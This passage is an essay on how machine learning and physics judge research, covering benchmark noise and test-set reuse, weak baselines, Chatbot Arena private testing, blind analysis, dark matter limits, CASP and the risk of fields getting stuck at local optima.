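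*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports steadier results. The researchers trained models to write code using three versions of a procedure, and ran each version three times. The standard deviation between runs was half a point or less for a model with 32 billion parameters, and roughly 0.7 to 1 point for one with 7 billion. Two versions of the larger model averaged 61.7 and 61.6 per cent. Because the researchers printed the spread beside the averages, readers can see that this is a tie. The spread can't be estimated from a single run, and even three runs give only a rough estimate.

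### Why a test set should wear out

A popular benchmark has a further problem, because thousands of people test models on the same data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the damage if they all fix their models in advance. Setting its bound for k models and n test items, 2k·exp(−2nε²), equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 items, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40,000)/20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points. So with 95 per cent probability, all thousand scores are within 2.3 points of the models' true accuracies. Because k is inside a logarithm, testing a million models would widen the margin only to about 3 points. The guarantee is too coarse to confirm a 0.3-point gain, but it rules out large errors.

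A test score stops being a reliable guide to performance on new items when people choose each model after seeing earlier scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates this with random guessing. Suppose a test has 10,000 items with two possible labels, and a researcher submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Nearly all of them score close to 50 per cent, and the luckiest probably scores under 52. The researcher then keeps the 500 or so sets that scored above 50 per cent and submits one more, in which each label is the majority vote of those sets. Each set in the vote matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these slight advantages. The final submission scores about 57 per cent, though it would still be right only half the time on new items.

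The formula gives a much wider margin when the researcher chooses each model after seeing earlier scores, because the margin must cover every model the researcher *might* have tested. If the list is fixed in advance, there are only k such models. But a score on n items can take n + 1 different values, and the researcher could try a different model after each one. After k rounds there may be as many as (n + 1)^k possible models. The logarithm of that number is k·ln(n + 1), so the margin grows with the square root of k. For 10,000 items and 1,000 rounds, the margin is about 68 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

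Researchers can overfit a test set without cheating. On many benchmarks, they have the test labels on their own computers. They also take ideas from published papers, which, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out, presumably report only the best of the many models tried on the test set. A whole field can therefore behave like one researcher making thousands of submissions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gave an algorithm for checking many such models against one test set without overfitting to it, but most benchmarks continued to use the ordinary method.

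### What happened on new images

By 2019 researchers had been testing models on the same ImageNet images for years, and they had good reason to fear that the scores had become meaningless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. Then they tested models from roughly a decade of research on the new images.

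| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On the new ImageNet test images, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The rankings barely changed, and the newest models lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and to about 1.7 on CIFAR-10. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most past scores to learn from.

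The researchers traced much of the fall to how people had chosen the images. At least ten paid workers saw each candidate photograph and said whether it showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test when the researchers used the photographs that workers accepted most often, but about 12 points lower when the researchers matched the original rate of acceptance as closely as they could. Every photograph was correctly labelled in both cases, so an accuracy of 83 per cent on ImageNet depends heavily on which photographs people selected for the test.

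This is good evidence that ten years of better scores reflected better models, but much weaker evidence for any single paper's gain. The top model's lead of 0.4 points over NASNet became a tie on the new images. Each score there has a margin of error of about one point either way, so a test of this size could not confirm a lead that small. Recht and colleagues also concede that overfitting might have caused a similar drop in every model's score, which would leave the rankings intact.

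Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, offers a cleaner test. Entrants predict labels for a whole test set, but during the contest they see only their score on a public part of it. The score on the rest, the private part, decides the winner. Since a random split makes the two parts equally hard, any systematic drop from public to private score should come from entrants adapting to the public part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions.

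Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. Kaggle had used plain accuracy in 34 of the contests, and in all but five of these the average gap between public and private scores was within about two points, with scores falling roughly as often as they rose. Four of the five exceptions had very small test sets or data from very few people, and in the fifth the organisers had not split the data randomly. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. The top tenth of entries showed signs of mild overfitting, typically worth less than one point. An effect of that size hardly matters when judging whether the field has progressed, but it could account for all of a 0.3-point gain.

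Researchers have several explanations for why reusing test sets did so little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes it partly to models making many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand similar models causes much less overfitting to the test set than testing a thousand different ones. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that a test with many possible labels is harder to overfit than one with two.

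Another explanation is the publishing standard itself. If researchers only care whether a model beats the record, and ignore all the scores that fall short, they learn much less about the test set from each attempt. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes an algorithm, the Ladder, that enforces this rule by announcing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. The best score on the leaderboard then stays close to the model's true performance even after very many attempts. The field's lack of interest in losing methods may therefore have helped keep its benchmarks reliable.

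All these studies of reuse cover image classifiers and contest entries from 2019 or earlier. Their reassuring results may not apply to current language models, because developers train these models on much of the public web, where test questions often circulate with their answers.

### Gains that disappear under equal tuning

Testing on new data cannot reveal an unfair comparison. Before training, researchers choose settings called *hyperparameters*, such as how much the model changes after each mistake, and good choices can improve the score considerably. A team may spend months finding the best settings for its own method and an afternoon on the baseline, or copy the baseline's score from an old paper. The baseline will then score lower on both old and new test data. The team's trained model does predict better, but the reason may be the extra months spent on its settings rather than the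 method itself.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested the published improvements in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and his colleagues compared old and new methods under the same conditions, with all of them properly tuned, the improvement was marginal at best.

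Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found a similar problem in systems that recommend films or products. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, they tried to reproduce 18 neural network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older techniques, such as recommending what similar customers liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh did better but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

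*The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, cites a similar result for generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other. With enough tuning, most of the differences researchers had claimed between versions disappeared.

In physics and engineering, the baseline is often a conventional numerical solver, and the claim is that a neural network gets the answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed such claims for the equations that describe fluids. Of 76 papers reporting that machine learning beat a standard solver, 60 had compared it with a weak baseline. A fair comparison needs an efficient solver and either equal accuracy or equal running time. If a neural network gives a rough answer in one second and the solver takes a minute to give a far more precise one, the network is not necessarily sixty times faster, because the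 solver might also produce a rough answer in a second on a coarser grid.

These re-tests show that false progress can last for years across a whole subfield. They don't show how common it is, because people tend to re-test areas they already suspect. Few researchers do this work, which is one reason some want conferences to have a track for refutations.

Authors can also gain an advantage through their choice of benchmarks. A method that is best on two tasks and worst on two others looks best overall if the field happens to have adopted the first two. *The Benchmark Lottery* uses "lottery" to mean this luck in which tasks a community adopts. According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers who compared models across benchmarks found that results on one rarely carried over to another.

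### Language models

Work on language models has brought back the problem of small test sets. Many claims about mathematical reasoning are based on AIME, an American school competition whose 2024 edition has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on those questions 20 times each. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model gets different questions right each time.

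Reported standard deviations between runs are 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since the standard deviation on 30 independent questions cannot exceed about 9 points. Either way, the noise is larger than many published gains. Scores also moved by up to 15 points when the setting that controls how random the answers are was changed, and by up to 8 when the same model ran on different computers. Some developers had averaged 64 runs, while others had reported just one.

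Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested several small models under the same conditions. The models' developers had started from a model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, and had trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In the re-test, most of the reported gains shrank to within the normal variation in the starting model's scores. Models trained on worked solutions improved more consistently.

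The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs, which reduces the noise from random answers, but every run still uses the same 30 questions. Their finding applies to small open models from early 2025 and does not establish whether reinforcement learning works in general. In their own tests, OpenReasoner-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, performed well throughout.

Chatbot leaderboards have a different weakness. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested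 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

This raises a company's score even if all its versions are equally good. The Arena's scores typically have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The luckiest of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true strength. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. It is less clear how much companies gain in practice. The paper reports a simulated benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

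Companies whose models appear often in the Arena also collect more of the public's questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test made of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They say they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed Cohere's model less often than others. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

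### The same mistakes in psychology

Many of these problems would be familiar to psychologists, who found in the 2010s that a large number of their published experiments did not work when others repeated them. Hullman and colleagues drew on hundreds of papers to compare how researchers go wrong in social psychology and in machine learning.

| | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
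| What gets a paper published | A statistically significant effect | A score above the state of the art |
| Where the noise comes from | Few participants, imprecise measurements | Few training runs, small test sets |
| What researchers adjust after seeing results | Which data to exclude, which analysis to run | How to filter the data, which metric to report |
| What they leave out of the paper | The other analyses they tried | The other models they trained |

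In both fields, researchers aim for a threshold that is supposed to indicate a real finding, and they have enough freedom in their choices to reach it without one. This does not require dishonesty, because someone who tries several reasonable analyses will naturally prefer the one that reaches the threshold. The comparison is based on other people's criticisms rather than on measurements of how often each error occurs, so we cannot conclude from it which field is less reliable.

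Hullman and colleagues also argue that a typical claim in either field is very hard to refute. A psychologist who predicts an effect without saying how large it is can explain away almost any failure to find it. If a machine learning paper reports that a method scored 94 per cent on an image dataset, new data cannot contradict that, because nobody has specified the wider population of images that the dataset represents. Hullman and colleagues say that when researchers have collected new samples anyway, the original claims have not held. On the image benchmarks that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the scores did not hold, but the rankings largely did.

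They think machine learning may find its problems easier to fix, because its researchers admire people who redefine a task to overcome a weakness. For example, after some researchers showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel an image, others made resistance to such changes a separate goal and developed training methods to achieve it.

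## What do the physical sciences reward?

Physics journals publish many papers that do not improve on any earlier prediction. Their editors and reviewers ask whether a result is important, and a careful search that found nothing can count as important. This leaves more room than a leaderboard does for both judgement and fashion. Physicists, like machine learning researchers, have records to beat, and many failed experiments in both fields go unpublished.

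### Importance instead of a score

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging research. In *organic evaluation*, a few reviewers decide whether to publish a paper, and then the whole field spends years judging its worth by using or ignoring it. People weigh many qualities at once, such as novelty, robustness and cost, and nobody is in charge. In *formal evaluation*, a central body picks one or two qualities and a standard way of measuring them, so that everyone gets a clear answer quickly. For example, microbiologists may take years to settle what a discovery about a bacterium means, but doctors who want to treat patients with it can't wait that long, so they run a clinical trial.

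Koch and Peterson say that most fields use both formal and organic evaluation, with formal evaluation mainly for applied work, and that AI is unusual in relying on formal evaluation for nearly everything. A revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that the opacity of deep networks made organic evaluation harder. If nobody can see why a model works, reviewers have little to discuss except its score.

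In 2013, the editors of *Physical Review Letters* (PRL), an American Physical Society journal, asked authors and referees to explain how each paper met at least one of four criteria, which *Secrets of PRL* (Garisto, 2018) reproduces. The paper could substantially advance a field, open a significant new area, solve, or take a significant step towards solving, a critical problem, or be of great general interest, "based, for example, on scientific aesthetics". The current list also includes new techniques, according to *Is Your Paper Ready for Physical Review Letters?*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks.

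The criteria don't include better prediction, although it could help a paper meet any of them. Machine learning conferences also ask about significance and originality, so the written rules differ less than one might expect. The larger difference is that physics reviewers usually have no common number for comparing papers. For example, they can't use error rate to rank a paper on black holes against one on splashing droplets.

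Chaté (2025), the lead editor of *Physical Review Letters*, writes in *Selective yet Inclusive* that decisions depend mostly on what reviewers think of a paper's technical soundness and on "subjective criteria of importance and impact". The editors reject many papers without sending them to reviewers, presuming that the work is valid but not important enough. After they tightened their standards, the number of Letters fell from 3,787 in 2012 to 2,502 in 2015.

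In 2025, the median paper in Physical Review Letters (PRL) took 179 days from submission to acceptance, according to American Physical Society figures quoted by Manusights. That is not especially slow, and the longer wait in organic evaluation comes after acceptance. Dan Shechtman reported quasicrystals, solids with an orderly pattern that never repeats, in PRL in 1984 and won the Nobel Prize for them in 2011.

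### A search that found nothing

Each year the editors of Physical Review Letters pick some of the journal's best papers. Their 2025 collection includes two searches for dark matter that found none. Dark matter is the unseen material that seems to make up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. One candidate is the WIMP, or weakly interacting massive particle, which would pass through ordinary matter leaving almost no trace.

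One of the searches used LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a detector deep underground in South Dakota with seven tonnes of liquid xenon at its centre. If a WIMP hit a xenon nucleus, the nucleus would recoil and give off light and electrons. How often this happens depends on the *cross section*, which is roughly how big a target the nucleus is for a WIMP. Physicists don't know the cross section, but they can work out how many collisions to expect for any given value.

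Suppose a cross section of 10⁻⁴⁷ square centimetres would produce ten collisions on average during an experiment, and the detector records none. If the cross section really were that large, the chance of recording none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so the physicists can rule it out. For a general cross section σ, with k as the average number of collisions per unit of σ,

P(no collisions) = e^(−kσ)

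To find the *upper limit* at 90 per cent confidence, physicists set this probability to 0.1, which gives kσ ≈ 2.3. The limit in this example is therefore 2.3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres. If the true value were larger, the experiment would have had a more than 90 per cent chance of recording at least one collision. Smaller values remain possible, so the limit does not show that WIMPs don't exist. Running the detector for twice as long would halve the limit, provided it still recorded nothing.

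Real detectors also record collisions from radioactive decay and other ordinary causes, so the LZ team has to model these and look for an excess. It found none in 280 days of data. Conference slides by Eriksen (2025) show that the best-fitting number of WIMPs was zero at every mass tested. *Hunting dark matter* (2026) gives the resulting limit as 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres for a particle about forty times as heavy as a proton. Theorists who predicted a larger value for such a particle must now revise their theories or explain why the assumptions behind the limit are wrong. One assumption is the amount of dark matter passing through the Earth, which astronomers can only estimate.

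A limit can also come out stronger by chance, because a detector seems more sensitive than it is when fewer background events than usual turn up. The LZ team therefore capped the strength of its reported limit at a level calculated from the detector's expected performance. The cap kept the team from benefiting from luck, whereas a researcher who trains a network five times and reports only the best run does benefit from it.

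Teams plot their limits on the same graph, where lower is better, so it looks much like a leaderboard. According to Eriksen's slides, LZ beat the previous best limit by more than a factor of four, and Berkeley Lab's *LZ's record-setting limits on dark matter interaction published in PRL* (2025) announces a record in its title. But physicists also learn from searches that don't set a record. *WIMP Dark Matter Search using a 3.1 Tonne-Year Exposure* (2025) reports a best limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ from XENONnT, another xenon detector. That limit is nearly eight times weaker than LZ's, but it comes from a separate detector with different faults.

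A null result like this is useful because the physicists can say what they would have seen if the particle were there. When a machine learning method fails to beat a baseline, researchers rarely say how large an advantage their experiment could have detected, so a reader can't tell whether the method is useless or the test was too weak to show its advantage.

### Constants, instruments and untested theories

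The same 2025 collection contains a more precise measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a short-lived and heavier relative of the electron. The muon's magnetism is about 0.1 per cent stronger than the simplest theory predicts, and the Muon g−2 Collaboration measured this excess to 127 parts per billion. Every theory of particles, including those nobody has thought of yet, has to reproduce the number, although the measurement doesn't predict or explain anything by itself. Physicists' best prediction of the excess is still several times less precise. Manusights warns that PRL often rejects record-precision measurements if the paper doesn't connect them to an open question.

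Physicists can also publish papers about an instrument before it has produced any results. *Projected WIMP sensitivity of the LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) dark matter experiment* (Akerib, Akerlof and colleagues, 2018) calculated what LZ should be able to detect, and *The LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) Experiment* (Akerib, Akerlof and colleagues, 2019) described the machine. Other scientists could therefore criticize the design early and later compare the detector's performance with the forecast. Garisto's list of Nobel-winning research from the journal includes a 1982 paper on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can make images of individual atoms and owed much of its value to what other people would do with it.

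Theorists sometimes publish decades before anyone can test their ideas. In 1964 PRL published two papers, one by François Englert and Robert Brout and one by Peter Higgs, on how certain particles could have mass. Physicists did not find the particle Higgs predicted until 2012. No held-out test could have supported the theory in 1964, because the data did not exist. Peer review nearly missed the value of Higgs's paper. Another journal, *Physics Letters*, had rejected it, and he added the remark about a new particle before sending it to PRL.

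Physicists also care about prediction, and they particularly value predictions about things nobody has observed. A physicist would give more credit for one correct prediction about an unknown particle than for a slightly better fit to familiar ones. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the gravity we feel on Earth also keeps the Moon in its orbit, so a theory of one applies to the other. He thinks deep learning has few theories that apply so far beyond the conditions in which they were developed. A held-out test usually checks a model only on more data of the kind it was trained on.

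### Blind analysis and five sigma

Physicists usually can't hold back labelled test data, because nobody knows the right answers, but they can still fool themselves. In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman told students about measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's early value was slightly too low, and later values rose gradually instead of jumping to the correct one. Feynman said this happened because people who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, while people who got a number close to his did not look so hard.

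*Blind analysis* prevents this by hiding the answer until the researchers have finalized their method. The muon result depends on the rate of a clock. Two people outside the collaboration set the clock slightly off its nominal rate and kept the true setting secret. The analysts could study the data freely but could not calculate the real answer until the collaboration agreed to reveal the setting.

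The LZ team was looking for rare events, so it used a different method, adding fake WIMP signals to the data without telling the analysts which ones were fake. An analyst who explained away an awkward event, or bent the rules to keep an exciting one, might be doing it to a fake. The team removed the fakes only after it settled the rules for selecting events. As with a held-out test, people had to make their choices before seeing how those choices affected the result.

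Particle physicists also use a high statistical threshold, because blinding does not protect against chance. They express the strength of a signal in *sigma*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what the background should produce. By convention, they speak of "evidence" at three sigma and claim a discovery at five. If there were nothing new to find, chance would produce a three-sigma excess about once in 740 experiments and a five-sigma excess about once in 3.5 million.

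Five sigma would be a very demanding standard for machine learning. If two image classifiers have accuracies near 94 per cent and each is tested on its own 10,000 images, the better one needs a lead of about 1.7 percentage points to reach five sigma. Many published gains are much smaller. Physicists also publish weaker signals. The 2025 collection includes a paper from a team at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva whose title claims only "evidence".

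Physicists set such a high threshold partly because they look in many places, and the more places they look, the more likely they are to find something odd by chance. They call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. The threshold also allows for equipment faults they may have overlooked, which would make the real uncertainty larger than the calculated one.

But no significance threshold can make up for a large fault in an experiment. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from Geneva to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result had a significance of six sigma, and the team had analysed its data blind. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable. Other detectors in the same laboratory soon found neutrinos arriving at the expected time. Repeating a measurement with different equipment protects against this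 kind of mistake, but it can be slow and expensive.

### Thirty theories for one event

In September 2026 the LZ team announced a signal that it could not explain, a single recoil with an energy of 248 kiloelectronvolts, in a range where it expected very little background (LZ, 2026). The team had compared its data with many models of dark matter, and the strongest signal for any of them was 3.4 sigma. If the team had tested only one model, chance would produce a signal that strong about once in 3,000 experiments. After the team corrected for testing many models (the look-elsewhere effect), the signal was 2.6 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 200 experiments. That is roughly the correction for fourteen independent tests.

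The team did not claim a discovery. In *Has LZ seen a WIMP?*, a post on an astronomy blog, telescoper (2026) cautions that even if known background is unlikely to have produced the event, a WIMP may be an unlikely explanation too.

Theorists were less patient. Three papers from that month, *Does the High Energy LUX-ZEPLIN Event Suggest Hyperfine Atomic Dark Matter?* (2026), *LUX-ZEPLIN's Stairway to Heaνen* (2026) and *Exothermic dark matter and the 248 keV nuclear recoil in LUX-ZEPLIN* (2026), together cite about thirty others from the same month on the new LZ data. The proposed explanations include supersymmetric particles, extra dimensions and modified gravity. Nearly all of them must be wrong, since they explain one event in different ways. By mid-November PRL had published one of them, *Higgsino dark matter interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV nuclear-recoil event* (Freese and Theodosopoulos,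 2026).

Something similar happened in December 2015, when two teams at the Large Hadron Collider reported a faint excess that might have been a new particle. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on it, and Physical Review Letters published four of them together. The excess disappeared when the teams collected more data.

Chaté believes that relying on reviewers largely isolates PRL from "fashion waves and hype". These two cases suggest it does so only partly. But a theory paper takes few resources to write, and some of these theorists suggested ways to test their explanations with other detectors or at colliders. A machine learning researcher with a promising but untested idea would find it harder to publish at that stage.

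### Failures that physicists don't publish

A null result from LZ is easy to publish because many physicists wanted to know the answer and few other detectors could have provided it. An ordinary failed experiment in a university laboratory has neither advantage. *No result, no problem?* (Ball, 2016) reports quantum optics researcher Alexander Lvovsky's view that groups in his field often work on the same problems, so publishing their failures could help others avoid the same dead ends. Jian Wu, a physicist in Shanghai, complained in Physics World that general journals look for significant advances and are reluctant to take null results.

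Attempts to start journals for failed experiments have not gone well in the physical sciences. Physics World's *The importance of publishing null results* mentions one that seems to have produced only one volume. Authors also hold back negative results. In Rockefeller University's *The value of publishing negative data*, an editor discusses a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, in which researchers' main reasons for not submitting such results were that they expected rejection and did not know which journals would consider them. Hermansky and Morgan had suspected the same of authors in speech recognition.

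For *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Daniele Fanelli (2010) checked how many of 2,434 papers that reported testing a hypothesis also reported support for it. The share was lowest in space science, at 70.2 per cent, and highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5 per cent. The odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology than in space science. In a later study of more than 4,600 papers, Fanelli (2012) found that the share across all disciplines rose from about 70 per cent in 1990 to 86 per cent in 2007.

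These figures fit the idea that the physical sciences are more open to negative results, but they also show that even astronomers mostly publish positive results. They do not explain why the disciplines differ, because a field whose researchers tested safer hypotheses would report more positive results even if its journals treated every result alike. Fanelli found his papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". Particle physicists rarely use that phrase when they report a limit, so his sample probably misses many of the null results that physicists are best at publishing.

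### The dispute over string theory

String theorists are trying to describe gravity and all the known particles in a single theory. They propose that particles such as electrons are tiny vibrating strings in a space with more than three dimensions. In most versions of the theory, the strings are so small that seeing them directly would take about a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider.

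In 2006, Peter Woit's *Not Even Wrong* and Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* argued that string theory had come to dominate fundamental theoretical physics without a single confirmed prediction. The theory allows some 10⁵⁰⁰ different universes by a common estimate, so critics doubt that any observation could refute it. Smolin also complained that young theorists who worked on alternatives had trouble finding jobs.

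Defenders of string theory reply that it has passed difficult tests of another kind. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to count the internal states of certain idealised black holes, and their answer matched the entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived by quite different reasoning. The philosopher Richard Dawid, in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), argued that physicists can have some confidence in an untested theory if they have looked hard for alternatives without finding any, and if earlier theories from the same tradition turned out to be right. George Ellis and Joe Silk (2014) objected in *Nature* that physicists who demand less evidence put the reputation of science at risk.

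The black-hole calculation is good evidence that the mathematics is consistent, but it is not an observation. If Smolin is right about jobs, Dawid's argument is weaker than it looks, because physicists are unlikely to find alternatives that few people can make a living working on. Nobody can check what more people working on alternatives would have found. The critics describe a field that became narrow without any benchmark, so getting rid of leaderboards would not by itself guarantee variety.

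### A blind contest for proteins

Natural scientists have also used held-out tests, and the best-known example, from protein research, helped to win a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. For decades biologists tried to predict it from the order of the amino acids, but they often tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they could already look up, so nobody could be sure how well the methods worked.

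In 1994 John Moult and his colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published. The organisers send the order of each protein's amino acids to the competing teams, which must submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results, without knowing which team made which prediction.

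The main score runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, the assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and count how many amino acids are close to their true positions:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, and the other three use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

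CASP avoids the main weakness of a fixed benchmark, because each round uses new proteins and competitors can't look up the answers. The contest made claims of progress believable, but it didn't produce the ideas needed to make progress. In 2016, after more than twenty years of contests, the best scores on the hardest proteins were still around 40. DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

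Biologists accepted this result quickly for such a large claim because they already trusted the CASP contest. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The network predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. Biologists still study that question separately, and they can publish their work without winning at CASP. The contest formally tested one well-defined problem, while journals still judged the rest of the subject as usual.

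### Prediction spreads to other sciences

Scientists in many fields now use machine learning, and they may be adopting its standards along with its tools. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of research papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques, and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. They classified the techniques by purpose, with linear and logistic regression under *inference*, because researchers can see how much each factor contributes to an outcome, and deep networks under *prediction*, because they can be more accurate but are hard to interpret.

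The share of these papers that use regression has shrunk since about 2016, particularly in the health, life and social sciences. Deep learning has grown quickly in all of them, in what Méndez Isla and colleagues describe as two waves. From 2015 to 2021, scientists mostly trained networks on their own data and could report how they did it. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models, many of which belong to companies that do not reveal the training data. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive performance is replacing interpretability as grounds for accepting a claim, even in fields that used to require interpretability.

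It is clear from these numbers that deep learning has spread, but less clear that standards have changed. A paper's technique does not determine its purpose. An astronomer may use a neural network to find galaxies in photographs and then use those galaxies to test a theory, and a doctor may use logistic regression purely to predict who will fall ill. Scientists may also stop mentioning regression in their abstracts because it has become routine.

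The comparison with each field's overall growth can also mislead, because Méndez Isla and colleagues compare it with the growth of a technique's *share* of machine learning papers. Suppose a field and its use of regression both grow by 5 per cent in a year, while machine learning papers grow by 20 per cent. Regression has kept pace with the field, but it would appear to be falling behind because its share of machine learning papers has shrunk.

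The results are also limited evidence about physics. The underlying database counts computer science and engineering as "physical sciences", and these two fields supply just over half of the papers. Physicists who adopt the tools can adopt bad habits with them, as the weak baselines in research on fluid equations showed. But a change in how physics journals judge papers would be visible in their decisions, which Méndez Isla and colleagues did not study.

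The table compares the typical forms of the two systems. CASP would belong in the left column, and a machine learning paper that only proves a theorem would belong in the right.

| | Formal evaluation, typical of machine learning | Organic evaluation, typical of physics |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a result | Mainly a better score on a shared benchmark | Any discovery, limit, measurement, instrument or theory that reviewers find important |
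| What happens to failures | Authors rarely submit a method that loses | Journals publish sensitive searches that find nothing, but many other failures stay unpublished |
| How fast judgement comes | A score at once, a conference decision within months | About six months for acceptance at PRL, then years or decades of use by others |
| Who sets the goal | Whoever builds the benchmark, often a funder or company | Mostly researchers, though governments choose which large experiments to fund |

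## How can rewarding every improvement block a better method?

If a field publishes only methods that beat the current best, it can get stuck on a method that small changes can't improve, even though a very different design would do better. Three speech researchers made this argument in the 1990s. It is sound but limited. Researchers can often avoid the trap by adding the new method to the old one or by finding a test on which the new method scores higher. The argument also gives reviewers no way to tell the few bad methods that will become good from the many that won't.

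### An argument for higher error rates

When Bourlard (1995) wrote *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, speech researchers usually pursued whatever lowered the word error rate. He argued that this strategy seemed sensible but often suppressed innovation. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for so many years that almost any sufficiently new approach would make them less accurate at first, yet the hardest remaining problems would probably need new approaches. He gave examples of methods that had first raised the error rate and later improved recognition. In one case the error rate had reached 130 per cent, which is possible because words the system adds also count as errors.

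He published a longer version in a journal in 1996 with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan. In *Pushing the Envelope—Aside*, Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) called the earlier title whimsical and explained that the three had wanted to stop people from abandoning a new approach because its first results were poor.

Hermansky and Morgan gave the argument a mathematical form in 2003. They wrote error = F(P), where P is the list of settings that define a recogniser and F gives the resulting error rate. A *local optimum* is a list P* for which

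F(P*) ≤ F(P) for every P that researchers can reach from P* by one small change.

At a global optimum, the same is true for every possible P. Hermansky and Morgan thought F almost certainly had more than one low point. If so, researchers who keep only the changes that lower the error will end up at the bottom of whichever valley they started in. To reach a deeper valley, they would first have to accept a higher error, and few people will try this if nobody reports results from that stage.

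Nobody can write F down, and some choices in P, such as whether to use a hidden Markov model, don't come in small steps. The picture of hills and valleys therefore shows only that a field could get stuck. To show that a field has got stuck, one needs a reason to think real systems have such valleys.

### Why a better part can make a system worse

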